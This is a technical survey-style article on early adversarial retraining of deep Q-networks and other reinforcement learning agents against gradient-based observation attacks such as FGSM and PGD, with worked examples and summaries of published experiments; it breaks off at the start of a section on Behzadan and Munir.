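# Early adversarial retraining of deep Q-networks on gradient-perturbed observations

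## Background: deep Q-learning, gradient attacks and adversarial training

Adversarial retraining means further training an already trained agent while an attacker makes small changes to its observations. The hope is that the agent learns to perform well despite them. Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups tried this on agents for Atari video games and simulated control tasks. Many of these agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the future reward of each action from the current observation. The usual attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step calculation that needs little compute and came from research on image classifiers. Some agents recovered and resisted the attack they had trained on. Others failed to learn, and most of the gain disappeared in later tests with stronger attacks.

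An observation attack leaves the true state of the environment untouched. In the game of Pong the ball is where it was, and only the picture of it that reaches the agent is slightly wrong. The largest change the attacker may make to any input value is the perturbation budget, written ε. (Papers on reinforcement learning often use the same letter for the exploration rate, the share of moves that an agent makes at random. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

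### Q-learning and the DQN loop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of correct answers. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in state s, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a numerical reward r. In an Atari game, the reward is the change in the score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a good policy has a high expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, once for every step of delay.

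The Q-function assigns a number to each pair of state and action: Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Anyone who had the exact Q-function would also have an optimal policy, since it would be enough to take the action with the highest value in each state. The function satisfies an identity called the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the expected value over what the environment may do next:

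Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Q-learning turns this identity into an update. After each step it moves the old estimate some way towards the right-hand side, with a step size η:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

A bootstrapped target is a training target that combines observed reward with the learner's own estimate of what follows. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example in which an agent walks along three squares in a row and earns a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end. All estimates start at 0, with discount factor γ = 0.9 and learning rate η = 1. The first episode that reaches the end sets the value of the last step to 1. In the second episode the step before it gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third the first step gets 0.81. The 0.81 came from the learner's estimate for the next square, which in turn came from its estimate for the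 square after that.

A table with one entry per state works for three squares and is hopeless for video screens. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a convolutional neural network, the type common in image recognition. Its input is the screen and it has one output per action, so a single pass through the network gives the values of all the actions. With θ for the network's weights, training in its now standard form repeats the following loop:

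1. The agent receives an observation s. With a probability equal to the exploration rate it takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q(s, a; θ).
2. The program stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer.
3. It draws a random batch of old transitions from the buffer.
4. For each of them it computes the target y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), or simply y = r if the game ended at that point.
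5. It adjusts θ by one gradient step that reduces the squared error (y − Q(s, a; θ))².

Consecutive screens of a game are nearly identical, and neural networks train badly on long runs of such similar examples. The replay buffer breaks up these runs by letting the program draw stored transitions at random, and it lets the program use each transition many times. Random draws also damp a feedback loop described by Mnih and colleagues. If the best-looking move is to the left, the agent goes left and its new data come mostly from the left-hand side, until the estimates change and the data swing to the other side. Their buffer held the last million frames, which averages the data over many past versions of the policy. Q-learning can use data from these older policies because the target in step 4 uses the estimated value of the best next action, whichever action the agent took at the time.

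The weights θ⁻ belong to the target network, a copy of the Q-network that the program updates only at intervals. Without this copy, every gradient step on θ would also shift the targets, and training could become unstable. The 2013 algorithm computed y from the current weights; Murphy credits the target network to the 2015 version of DQN.

Exploration matters because the agent learns only about actions it has tried. In the 2013 experiments, the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there, so even late in training the agent chose one action in ten at random.

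The observation s is a stack of the last four frames. In Pong, a single frame shows only the ball's position, but four consecutive frames also show its direction and speed. Each frame is converted to greyscale and reduced to 84 × 84 pixels, so the stack holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, and an attacker can change any of them.

### Gradient attacks on a classifier and on a Q-network

Training a classifier means computing how its loss J changes with the weights and moving the weights downhill. FGSM uses the same machinery on the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took an image x with its correct label y, computed how the loss changes with each pixel, and moved every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

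x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes every pixel by the full budget ε, even pixels that barely affect the output. For a linear function, this is the most damaging change the budget allows. It shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the budget per pixel is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

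A Q-network has no correct label to use as y, because nobody knows the right move for an arbitrary screen of Space Invaders. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, therefore treated the network's highest-valued action as the correct class and used the cross-entropy between that action and the policy's output as the loss. A DQN always plays its highest-valued action, so its policy puts all the probability on one action, and a minute change to the input almost never changes which action that is. The loss is then flat and its gradient is zero for almost every input, which leaves FGSM without a direction. To get a usable gradient, they converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. They set the softmax's temperature, which controls how strongly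 it favours the top score, to 1. They used the softmax only to compute the attack, and the agent still played its highest-valued action.

The substitute label has a precedent in image classification, for a different reason. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that classifiers trained on FGSM images could score higher on attacked images than on clean ones, because a perturbation computed from the true label carries information about that label. They recommended using the model's most likely label instead. This is a precaution for a classifier, but an attacker of a Q-network has little choice. Using the substitute label also assumes, as Huang and colleagues state, that the policy already plays well. If the network's preferred move is bad, an attack that changes the move may improve its play.

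A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Take an input of four values, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4), and two actions with linear Q-functions:

Q(x, up) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 2.00

Q(x, down) = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄ = 1.90

The agent goes up, by a margin of 0.10. Subtracting the second set of weights from the first gives (1, −2, −1, 2), which is how the margin responds to each input value. The softmax probability of "down" is about 0.475, and the gradient of the loss is −0.475 times that list, with signs (−, +, +, −). With ε = 0.02 the attacked input is x′ = (0.48, 0.22, 0.82, 0.38), and the values become

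Q(x′, up) = 1.94 and Q(x′, down) = 1.96.

The agent now moves down, because the margin fell by 0.02 × (1 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 0.12, slightly more than its original value. Of the sixteen ways to move each of the four values up or down by exactly 0.02, only this one flips the action, so an attacker who picked signs at random would succeed one time in sixteen. For an Atari input the sum has 28,224 terms instead of four. If the network were linear, a budget of only 0.001 would move the margin by about 28 times the average absolute weight difference.

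With more than two actions, following the gradient lowers the preferred action's value relative to the average value of all the actions, weighted by their softmax probabilities. This loss does not depend on which action replaces the preferred one, though other attacks target the worst action.

Real networks are not linear, and the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss a little way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and pulls the result back whenever it strays outside the budget:

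xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y) ) ]

Here α is the step size and Π resets any value that lies more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) later used the attack on DQNs, running k FGSM steps of size ε/k so that the total change to any value can reach ε but not exceed it. On the linear example above, PGD would end at the same point as FGSM. Their results differ when the loss surface is curved, which matters when judging agents trained against FGSM alone.

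### Adversarial training of classifiers

The reinforcement learning groups borrowed a defence that attacks the training images, keeps their labels, and trains the network on the result. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and FGSM versions of each image equal weight in the loss, and recomputed the attack throughout training to fit the current network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM images with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean images also fell slightly, so the method seemed to improve robustness without a trade-off.

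Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the recipe its standard form as a min-max problem:

min_θ E_D [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss L the most for a given image x. In the outer problem, the trainer looks for weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution D, which consists of pairs of an image and its label. In practice, each training step runs an attack on a batch of images and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the attacked batch. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can change the network's answer. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the quality of the training depends on how well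 the attack approximates it.

FGSM approximates the inner maximum with one linear step. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, and they had some evidence that it comes close to the best a gradient-based attacker can do. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, the runs ended at very similar losses with no extreme outliers. This supports their conjecture but does not prove it, because gradient methods could miss isolated points with higher loss. Their networks reached over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tested, which was high for 2017. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images. Their paper came out in June 2017, a month after the first retraining experiment on a game-playing agent, so that experiment used the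 older FGSM method.

The min-max formula relies on a fixed label and a fixed dataset. The image changes by δ but its label y stays the same, which is reasonable because a 3 with imperceptible noise is still a 3. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to a labeller who copies the label from a nearby point. The data distribution D also stays the same regardless of the network's weights or the attacker's actions, so a network that misreads one image still gets the next one from the same distribution. A DQN has neither a fixed label nor a fixed dataset, because it computes its own targets and collects its own data by playing.

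### The attacks on trained Atari agents

This matters for reinforcement learning because small perturbations also disrupt trained policies. There was some reason to think that policies might resist them. An agent gathers its own training examples, so two agents trained on the same game from different random starting weights may see quite different screens and learn to rely on different features. This could make an attack built on one agent ineffective against the other.

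Early evidence against this came in January 2017 from *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017). Behzadan and Munir took snapshots of a DQN while it learned Pong, drew 100 random observations from its replay buffer, and tried to perturb them so that the network would choose a different action. FGSM often succeeded, though its success rate fell by about one percent for every 100,000 further training observations. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm, which alters selected input values, succeeded every time. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected a second network trained on the same stored experience from different initial weights. However, this part of the study counted only changed actions, which need not lower the score. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movement hardly matters while the ball is moving away from it.

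In February, Huang and colleagues measured how much perturbed inputs lower an agent's score. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms: DQN; trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which adjusts a policy directly and limits how far each update may change it; and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which trains a policy alongside an estimate of how good each state is. All three used the network architecture and four-frame input of the 2013 DQN, with brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and used up to three of those that scored within 80% of the maximum. The attacker perturbed a policy's input only after training had finished, and each reported score is an average over ten runs of the game.

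In the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network's weights, FGSM lowered the score significantly in every game and for every algorithm. In many cases a budget of ε = 0.001 was enough to cut it by half or more. That is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in a standard 8-bit image, whose 256 levels are about 0.004 apart on this scale. The networks' sensitivity to such a small change is striking, but it is a little less alarming as a security threat. Rounding would remove the change from an ordinary 8-bit image, so an attacker would have to write to the network's numerical input directly.

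The researchers also tried versions of FGSM that limit the total change instead of the change per pixel. One version capped the total at ε times the number of inputs and could distribute it freely among them. At ε = 0.001, the cap is about 28 units, enough to turn about 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. This version did the most damage at equal ε, perhaps because it could draw false objects. In one Pong example, it drew a false ball below the real one, and the paddle missed. The retraining studies mostly used the per-pixel limit, which allows only a faint pattern across the whole screen.

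The DQN policies were more susceptible than the TRPO and A3C policies, most clearly under the per-pixel attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This may be because a DQN changes its action as soon as another action's value becomes the highest, while TRPO and A3C policies sample actions from probabilities that shift more gradually. The experiment does not separate this effect from other differences between the algorithms, and the comparison used at most three policies per algorithm for each game, with only one for A3C on Seaquest.

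They also tested the black-box setting, where the attacker cannot see the target's weights, by computing the perturbation on one policy and applying it to another. Perturbations transferred better between policies trained with the same algorithm than between policies trained with different ones. Even across algorithms, scores dropped significantly in most games, especially at larger ε. Neither differences in training nor secret weights reliably protected the agents.

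Huang and colleagues ended by calling for defences, and the first they named was adding perturbed examples during training, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done for images. Most of the retraining work responded to the vulnerability they had found. Later in 2017, in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir cited their result among the demonstrations that deep reinforcement learning agents are fragile, complained that few researchers had worked on countermeasures, and trained DQNs under attack. Kos and Song (2017), however, who ran the first retraining experiment, report in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that they worked concurrently with Huang's group and independently of it. They attacked an A3C agent on Pong with the same preferred-action loss, found FGSM far more damaging than random noise, and retrained the agent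 on both kinds of perturbation in the same paper.

Behzadan and Munir had already doubted the borrowed defence in their January paper. They argued that adversarial training only increases the size of the perturbation an attacker needs, that finding all the adversarial examples is infeasible, and that the retrained network will have new ones of its own. These objections came from work on classifiers and applied equally to classifiers.

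## Where the perturbed frame enters the learning loop

A classifier's training step uses an attacked image only as the input, but a DQN uses each frame several times. The agent picks an action based on the frame and stores the frame in the replay buffer. Later training updates correct the network's value estimate for that frame and also use the frame as the next frame when computing the target for the preceding transition. Anyone who trains on attacked frames must choose which of these uses get the attacked version. Early researchers made different choices, and several did not report theirs.

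### Three procedures under one name

Let s be the true frame and s̃ an attacker's perturbed version of it within the budget ε. The environment always generates the reward r and the true next frame s′ from s and the action a.

In action-only perturbation, the agent sees s̃ while it plays, but the learning update uses true frames:

- Action: a = argmax_b Q(s̃, b; θ), apart from random exploratory moves
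- Stored transition: (s, a, r, s′)
- Update: move Q(s, a; θ) towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

The attack changes the agent's actions and therefore the states it reaches. The trainer needs both the original and perturbed versions of every frame, which are easy to get in a simulator.

In stored perturbation, the attacked frames also go into the buffer:

- Action: a = argmax_b Q(s̃, b; θ), apart from random exploratory moves
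- Stored transition: (s̃, a, r, s̃′)
- Update: move Q(s̃, a; θ) towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s̃′, a′; θ⁻)

This happens by default when someone places an attacker between the game and an unmodified DQN program, because the program has no other frame to store. If the attack hits each observation independently with probability p = 0.4, then 36% of the transitions in the buffer are clean at both ends, 16% are attacked at both ends, and 48% are attacked at one end only.

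With a consistency penalty, the agent plays and learns on clean frames, and attacked frames appear only in an extra loss term. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the DQN version:

- Action: a = argmax_b Q(s, b; θ), apart from random exploratory moves
- Stored transition: (s, a, r, s′)
- Loss: (y − Q(s, a; θ))² + κ · max{ max_ŝ max_{b≠a*} [ Q(ŝ, b; θ) − Q(ŝ, a*; θ) ], −c }

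Here y is the ordinary target computed from s′, a* is the network's preferred action on the clean frame, and ŝ ranges over every frame within the budget. The inner maximum finds the attacked frame on which some other action b has the highest value relative to a*. The preferred action a* therefore has the same role as the label in image classification. The penalty is positive if b overtakes a*, and it stops falling once a* leads by a small margin c. The weight κ sets how much the penalty counts relative to learning the values. The paper's algorithm replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which makes large errors count for less.

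### Which procedure the early studies used

Behzadan and Munir almost certainly used stored perturbation in their DQN experiments. They give no pseudocode, but their attacker alters a frame before the agent observes it. They also aim the attack at the target network's choice of best action, which would make little sense if the targets came from clean frames, and they attribute the agents' recovery to the share of perturbed experience in the replay buffer. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) likewise describes these agents as DQNs that use standard training techniques and adapt to an attack.

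In *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) assume that an adversarial entry in the replay buffer has the form (s̃, a, r, s′), where s̃ is the attacked frame, a is the action chosen from it, r is the reward, and s′ is the unperturbed successor of the true frame. Leaving the successor unperturbed simplifies the analysis, but an unmodified program under independent attacks would store attacked successors too.

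Kos and Song's retraining is harder to classify because they do not say whether the update used the original or the perturbed frames. Their A3C agent has no replay buffer and learns from the steps it has just played. They added noise or FGSM perturbations to each frame during retraining, which suggests that the network both acted and learned on perturbed frames. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, describe both this study and Behzadan and Munir's as attacks on DQN agents that put adversarial frames into the replay buffer, which is incorrect for Kos and Song.

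In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) give pseudocode for double DQN, in which the current network selects the next action and the target network scores it, and for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a policy for continuous actions alongside a Q-function. In both, the program computes an attacked state, picks the action from it, and passes that action to the environment together with the true state. The next line is only an instruction to update the weights according to the algorithm in question, so the pseudocode doesn't specify whether the true or the attacked state enters the buffer. It seems the more natural reading that the attack affects only the choice of action and the true state is stored, since the main variable in the loop holds the true state throughout. This reading also fits their stated purpose,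 which was to trick the agent into sampling its worst trajectories so that it would learn from them.

In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues trained policies with TRPO and added perturbations to the rollouts, the sequences of play from which the algorithm learns. Some perturbations moved the simulated robot itself, so the observed and true states were the same. Others changed only the observation, and for those it is unclear from the pseudocode whether the recorded sequence of states and actions contains the true states or the perturbed ones.

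The omission matters more for TRPO and A3C than for DQN. A policy-gradient update raises or lowers the probability of an action given the recorded frame. If the agent chose the action after seeing s̃ but the record contains s, the update adjusts a probability that did not produce the action. Q-learning tolerates this mismatch because its target does not depend on how the agent chose the action. Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared the two options for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method related to TRPO. Their algorithm stores attacked frames, and they found that training on the true frames instead gave worse performance, though they give no figures.

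### What each procedure can learn in the limit

With action-only perturbation, the target of Q-learning is still the Q-function of the game without an attacker. The update moves the estimates towards a solution of the Bellman equation, whose right-hand side does not depend on why the agent took action a. Let T be the operation that replaces every estimate with that right-hand side. When γ is below 1, T is a contraction, so if two tables of values differ by at most d in any entry, they differ by at most γd after T is applied to both. T therefore has exactly one fixed point, the clean optimal function Q*. Sampled updates converge to Q* if every state-action pair keeps occurring and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The attack cannot change the fixed point, but it can change how often each pair occurs, and a strong attack may keep the agent out of parts of the environment altogether.

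As Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, an attacker can still exploit an accurate Q*. Given the attacked frame s̃, the retrained agent plays argmaxₐ Q*(s̃, a), just as an agent trained without an attacker would. It looks up correct values for the wrong state, so in principle retraining gives the greedy policy no protection.

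In a three-state environment from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the best policy on clean observations takes action 2 in state S₁ and action 1 in S₂ and S₃. If an attacker shows the agent S₂ when it is in S₁, and S₁ when it is in S₂ or S₃, that policy picks the wrong action in every state. It gets no reward, which is worse than a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random.

Stored perturbation can avoid this problem. Suppose a Pong agent should move up, but the attacked frame s̃ makes it move down, and it loses the point. Action-only training records that moving down from the true frame s was a mistake, which the network's Q-values probably reflected already. Stored perturbation records that moving down after seeing s̃ was a mistake, so Q(s̃, down) falls and the agent may choose differently when it sees a similar attacked frame. The best argument for retraining under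 attack is that the agent can learn from the consequences of being fooled. Image classification has no counterpart to this, because the trainer supplies the correct label.

In the three-state example, an agent could learn to take action 2 when it sees S₂ and action 1 when it sees S₁. Against that attacker, this rule gives the right action in every true state, so the agent would recover the full clean reward. But the rule works only as long as the attacker behaves the same way. If the attack stops, the agent picks the wrong action in both S₁ and S₂.

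In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that when an attacker follows a fixed rule, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent receives only indirect evidence about the true state. Different true states may produce the same attacked frame, so the best policy may need to remember what it saw and did earlier. They illustrate this on a small grid with a goal and several traps, where the attacker may report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. An agent whose policy was computed exactly, without a neural network, repeatedly walks into a trap. A planning program given the same problem produced a controller with eight memory states that almost eliminates the effect of the attack.

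That result is encouraging for stored perturbation, but the planner had a full description of the environment and the attacker, which a DQN lacks, and a DQN's memory is limited to its four stacked frames. In actual retraining, FGSM recomputes its perturbations from the current network, so the attacker changes as the network does. Attacked frames in the targets can also bias the values the network learns.

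A consistency penalty works even if the agent is never fooled during training. If the penalty reaches its minimum on every frame the agent meets, no attack within the budget can change the agent's actions, so its score under attack equals its clean score. This requires the same action to be right for all frames within the budget of one another. That assumption is reasonable for tiny changes to the pixels of an Atari screen, but it fails in the three-state example, where the attacker can swap states that need different actions, so no policy can both minimize the penalty and play the clean game perfectly.

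### A direct test of action-only perturbation

Venkatesh and colleagues put the convergence argument to an experimental test. They started from a defence called belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. Its agent keeps a set M of all the true states that are consistent with what it has seen and done so far. For each action it finds the lowest value over the states that are in M and within the budget of the current observation, and then it takes the action for which this worst case is best:

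a = argmaxₐ min_{m ∈ M ∩ B(s̃)} Q(m, a)

where B(s̃) is the set of states within the budget of s̃. The original method applies this worst-case reasoning both when it acts and when it computes training targets. The researchers built a second version that uses the worst-case rule to collect data under attack, but learns from the ordinary greedy target on true states and plays greedily when training is over. This is action-only perturbation with a more cautious way of choosing training moves than Pattanaik and colleagues used. The convergence argument covers both, since it allows any way of choosing moves that keeps visiting everything.

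They then tested the two learned Q-functions under both the greedy rule and the worst-case rule. Comparing the four combinations shows how much the agent gained from training and how much it gained from its decision rule at test time. The baseline was a standard Q-learning agent that played greedily.

The first environment is a 5 × 5 grid. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching the gold, and loses 10 for hitting the bomb. The attacker can report the agent's true cell or one next to it. Every agent began with 2,000 episodes of standard Q-learning, and the two defended versions then trained for another 500 episodes under attack. The researchers repeated this with 500 random seeds and evaluated the agents against 21 attackers trained by reinforcement learning. An episode ends after 1,000 steps, so an average score near −1,000 means the attacker usually trapped the agent in a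 loop.

| Learned Q-function | Rule at test time | No attack | Attackers trained against the same rule | Worst of 21 attackers and no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Greedy | 7.35 | −612 | −969 |
| Action-only | Greedy | 7.45 | −564 | −950 |
| Action-only | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |

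Under the greedy rule, action-only training did about as well as standard Q-learning. Its 48-point advantage in the fourth column is small compared with the standard deviation of 158 among the averages produced by the three attackers trained against the standard agent. In the last column, the two agents tied on 75% of seeds. The pessimistic Q-function was no better with greedy action selection, so neither kind of training made the Q-function itself robust.

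Changing the test rule helped more than using the pessimistic target. In the last column, the worst-case rule beat the greedy rule on 76% of seeds for the action-only Q-function and on 90% for the pessimistic one. When both agents used the worst-case rule, the pessimistic Q-function beat the action-only one on 65% of seeds.

However, the worst-case agents were hardly robust on this grid. With nobody attacking, they scored around −700, while the greedy agents scored about 7. Their set of possible states rarely shrank to a single cell, and when three or four candidates remained, some next to the bomb, agents following the cautious rule often never reached the gold. About 70% of the pessimistic agent's clean episodes ran to the step limit. In the fourth column, the worst-case rule did not even raise the action-only agent's average, although the attackers there could also see the agent's set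 of possible states.

The second environment, a continuous version of the grid, gives a clearer result. The agent moves in steps of 0.5, and the attacker may shift each coordinate by up to 0.25. A small neural network replaces the table. The discount factor is 0.99, unlike on the first grid, where it was 1, so the contraction argument now applies. Over ten seeds, a search attack that tried 32 candidate observations at each step brought the standard agent from 4.08 to −20.75 and the action-only agent from 4.60 to −16.12. A trained attacker brought them to −18.12 and −14.06, respectively. The gaps between the two agents, about 4 points, are well within the spread between seeds (standard deviation 8 to 10).

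For five of those seeds, the researchers also swapped the test rules. Against the search attack, the action-only network averaged −17.01 when it played greedily and 1.86 when it used the worst-case rule with the same weights. The same change raised the pessimistic network's average from −15.44 to 0.82. Here the worst-case rule reduced performance little or not at all without an attacker, and the pessimistic target added no measurable protection.

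In CartPole, the third environment, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step, up to 500. The researchers trained a double DQN on clean observations, froze all but its last layer, and continued training under attack with a budget of 0.05 per input value. The averages over five seeds were:

| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
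| Standard, greedy | 500 | 291 | 300 |
| Action-only, greedy | 418 | 131 | 134 |
| Pessimistic, worst-case | 500 | 484 | 459 |

Action-only training left the agent worse off than no retraining. The convergence argument gives a reason to expect no gain, but not a loss, so something else must have gone wrong. One seed fell to 128 points even without an attack, which looks like ordinary training instability. The comparison with the pessimistic agent is also uneven, because the researchers kept that agent's best checkpoint by clean score and describe no such selection for the action-only agent. They avoided this problem in a further check by applying the worst-case rule to the original network, with no retraining under attack. It scored 500 under both random noise and the search attack, but the rule made each CartPole decision about 34 times slower in the main comparison.

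These experiments support the convergence argument, but the environments are very small, with 25 cells, two coordinates and four physical measurements. The last two results rest on ten seeds or fewer, and in CartPole the worst-case rule was much weaker when the budget doubled. On the grid, an attacked observation is another cell that the agent could be in, and the agent has learned correct values for that cell, whereas an attacked Atari frame is usually a picture that the game would never produce. Under action-only perturbation the network never trains on such pictures, so its values for them depend on how it generalises from clean frames. Neither the convergence argument nor these experiments can establish how well it generalises.

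## Retraining on Atari frames

The first two groups to retrain game-playing agents under attack both used Atari games, but they measured different abilities, resilience and robustness. Resilience is the ability to recover a lost score during training while the attack continues. Robustness is the ability of a finished policy, with fixed weights, to keep its score under attack. Behzadan and Munir drew this distinction, in slightly looser terms, in December 2017. An agent can have one without the other. For example, a Pong agent might recover completely while the attacker perturbs one frame in five, then lose nearly every point when the attacker perturbs every frame.

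Other researchers used the words differently. Earlier in 2017, Kos and Song used "resilience" to describe agents that they had frozen before testing, which is robustness in the sense above. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, applied both words to finished policies. They defined resilience as the smallest number of perturbations that causes the greatest possible loss of reward, and robustness as the greatest loss that an attacker can cause with a fixed number of perturbations. They measured both on CartPole with an attacker that could force any action. A DQN lost almost all of its 500 points after about 7 forced actions on average, and an agent trained with A2C, a synchronous relative of A3C, after about 9. With only five forced actions allowed, the DQN lost 462.5 points and the A2C agent 224. These measurements cannot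 show whether an agent under attack would recover through further training.

### Kos and Song: A3C on Pong

Kos and Song trained an A3C agent on Pong until it had reached the optimal score for several episodes. The agent received greyscale frames of 42 × 42 pixels, each with a sixteenth as many pixels as the four-frame stack used by a standard Atari DQN.

They first attacked this baseline agent, without retraining it, using FGSM and uniform noise, which adds a random amount between 0 and a maximum β to each pixel. Noise with β of 0.02 or less made little difference, but β of at least 0.05 severely damaged the agent's play. FGSM, tested here at budgets of 0.001 and 0.005, succeeded with much smaller perturbations.

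They also tried computing perturbations on only some frames. An FGSM perturbation on every tenth frame, with clean frames in between, did little harm. But when they reused each perturbation on the next nine frames, the attack worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. A third version perturbed a frame only when the agent's value estimate was above 1.4, a sign that it was close to scoring. This did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, although both attacks perturbed about the same number of frames per episode (120 and 125).

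For the retraining experiments, the baseline agent continued to train while every frame carried either noise or an FGSM perturbation. Once it was playing well again, Kos and Song froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM. They plotted six combinations, two for each test budget:

| FGSM budget in the test | Noise maximum β in retraining | FGSM budget ε in retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
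| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Kos and Song reported that retrained agents could withstand certain levels of FGSM if the noise or perturbation used in retraining was large enough. They thought retraining on FGSM might work better than retraining on noise, and called all of these results preliminary. They also found that the protection carried over to budgets "much greater (or smaller)" than the one used in retraining. The largest increase in their plots is fivefold, from 0.001 to 0.005. None of the six tests used the same FGSM budget as the retraining, so the plots can't show how much protection an agent loses when the budget changes.

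The noise result is perhaps more surprising, because an agent can gain some protection from FGSM without training on gradient attacks. Adding noise also takes less computation than FGSM, since it needs no gradients. However, the noise level β was 10 to 50 times the attack budget used in testing. Some of the gain could also come from the extra training itself. Kos and Song describe no control agent trained for the same additional time on clean frames, which would have tested this.

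Under their stopping rule, they tested an agent only after it was playing well again, so they measured the robustness of agents that had already shown resilience. They don't mention whether any agent failed to recover, and they give no scores on clean frames after retraining.

Kos and Song also mapped the actions that the policy chose around a single frame. One axis of the map was the FGSM direction, and the other was a random perpendicular direction. At each point they sampled the policy seven times and coloured the point by the most common action. The baseline agent's map was fragmented, and small changes to the frame could switch the action. The maps of agents retrained with noise or FGSM looked even more fragmented. The maps were still fragmented after Kos and Song merged Pong's six actions into their three distinct effects (up, down and no movement).

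This fits poorly with the idea that retraining teaches an agent to choose the same action for every frame within the perturbation budget. The maps extend only to about 0.08. If the two directions have length 1, as Kos and Song's word "normalized" suggests, an FGSM perturbation of 0.001 on 1,764 pixels has length 0.001 × √1,764 = 0.042, about halfway to the edge. A perturbation of 0.005 has length 0.21, far outside the map. On that assumption, the agent retrained at 0.005 still switched actions well within the distance it had trained on.

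The maps are weak evidence, though. They show one frame and one network of each kind, and Kos and Song judged the fragmentation by eye. An A3C policy samples its actions, so when two actions are about equally likely, either could easily be the most common of seven draws. Sampling noise may therefore account for part of the fragmentation. Many of the changes in action may also have no effect on the score.

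Zhang and colleagues misdescribed this study, and so did *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes the retraining as helping a "classification model". Pattanaik and colleagues correctly identified the agent as A3C in the year of the experiment, and Ilahi, Usama and colleagues did so in 2020 in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Mistaking the agent for a DQN matters because Behzadan and Munir's explanation of recovery relies on the replay buffer, which A3C lacks, so it cannot apply to Kos and Song's agent.

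### Behzadan and Munir: DQN on Pong and Breakout

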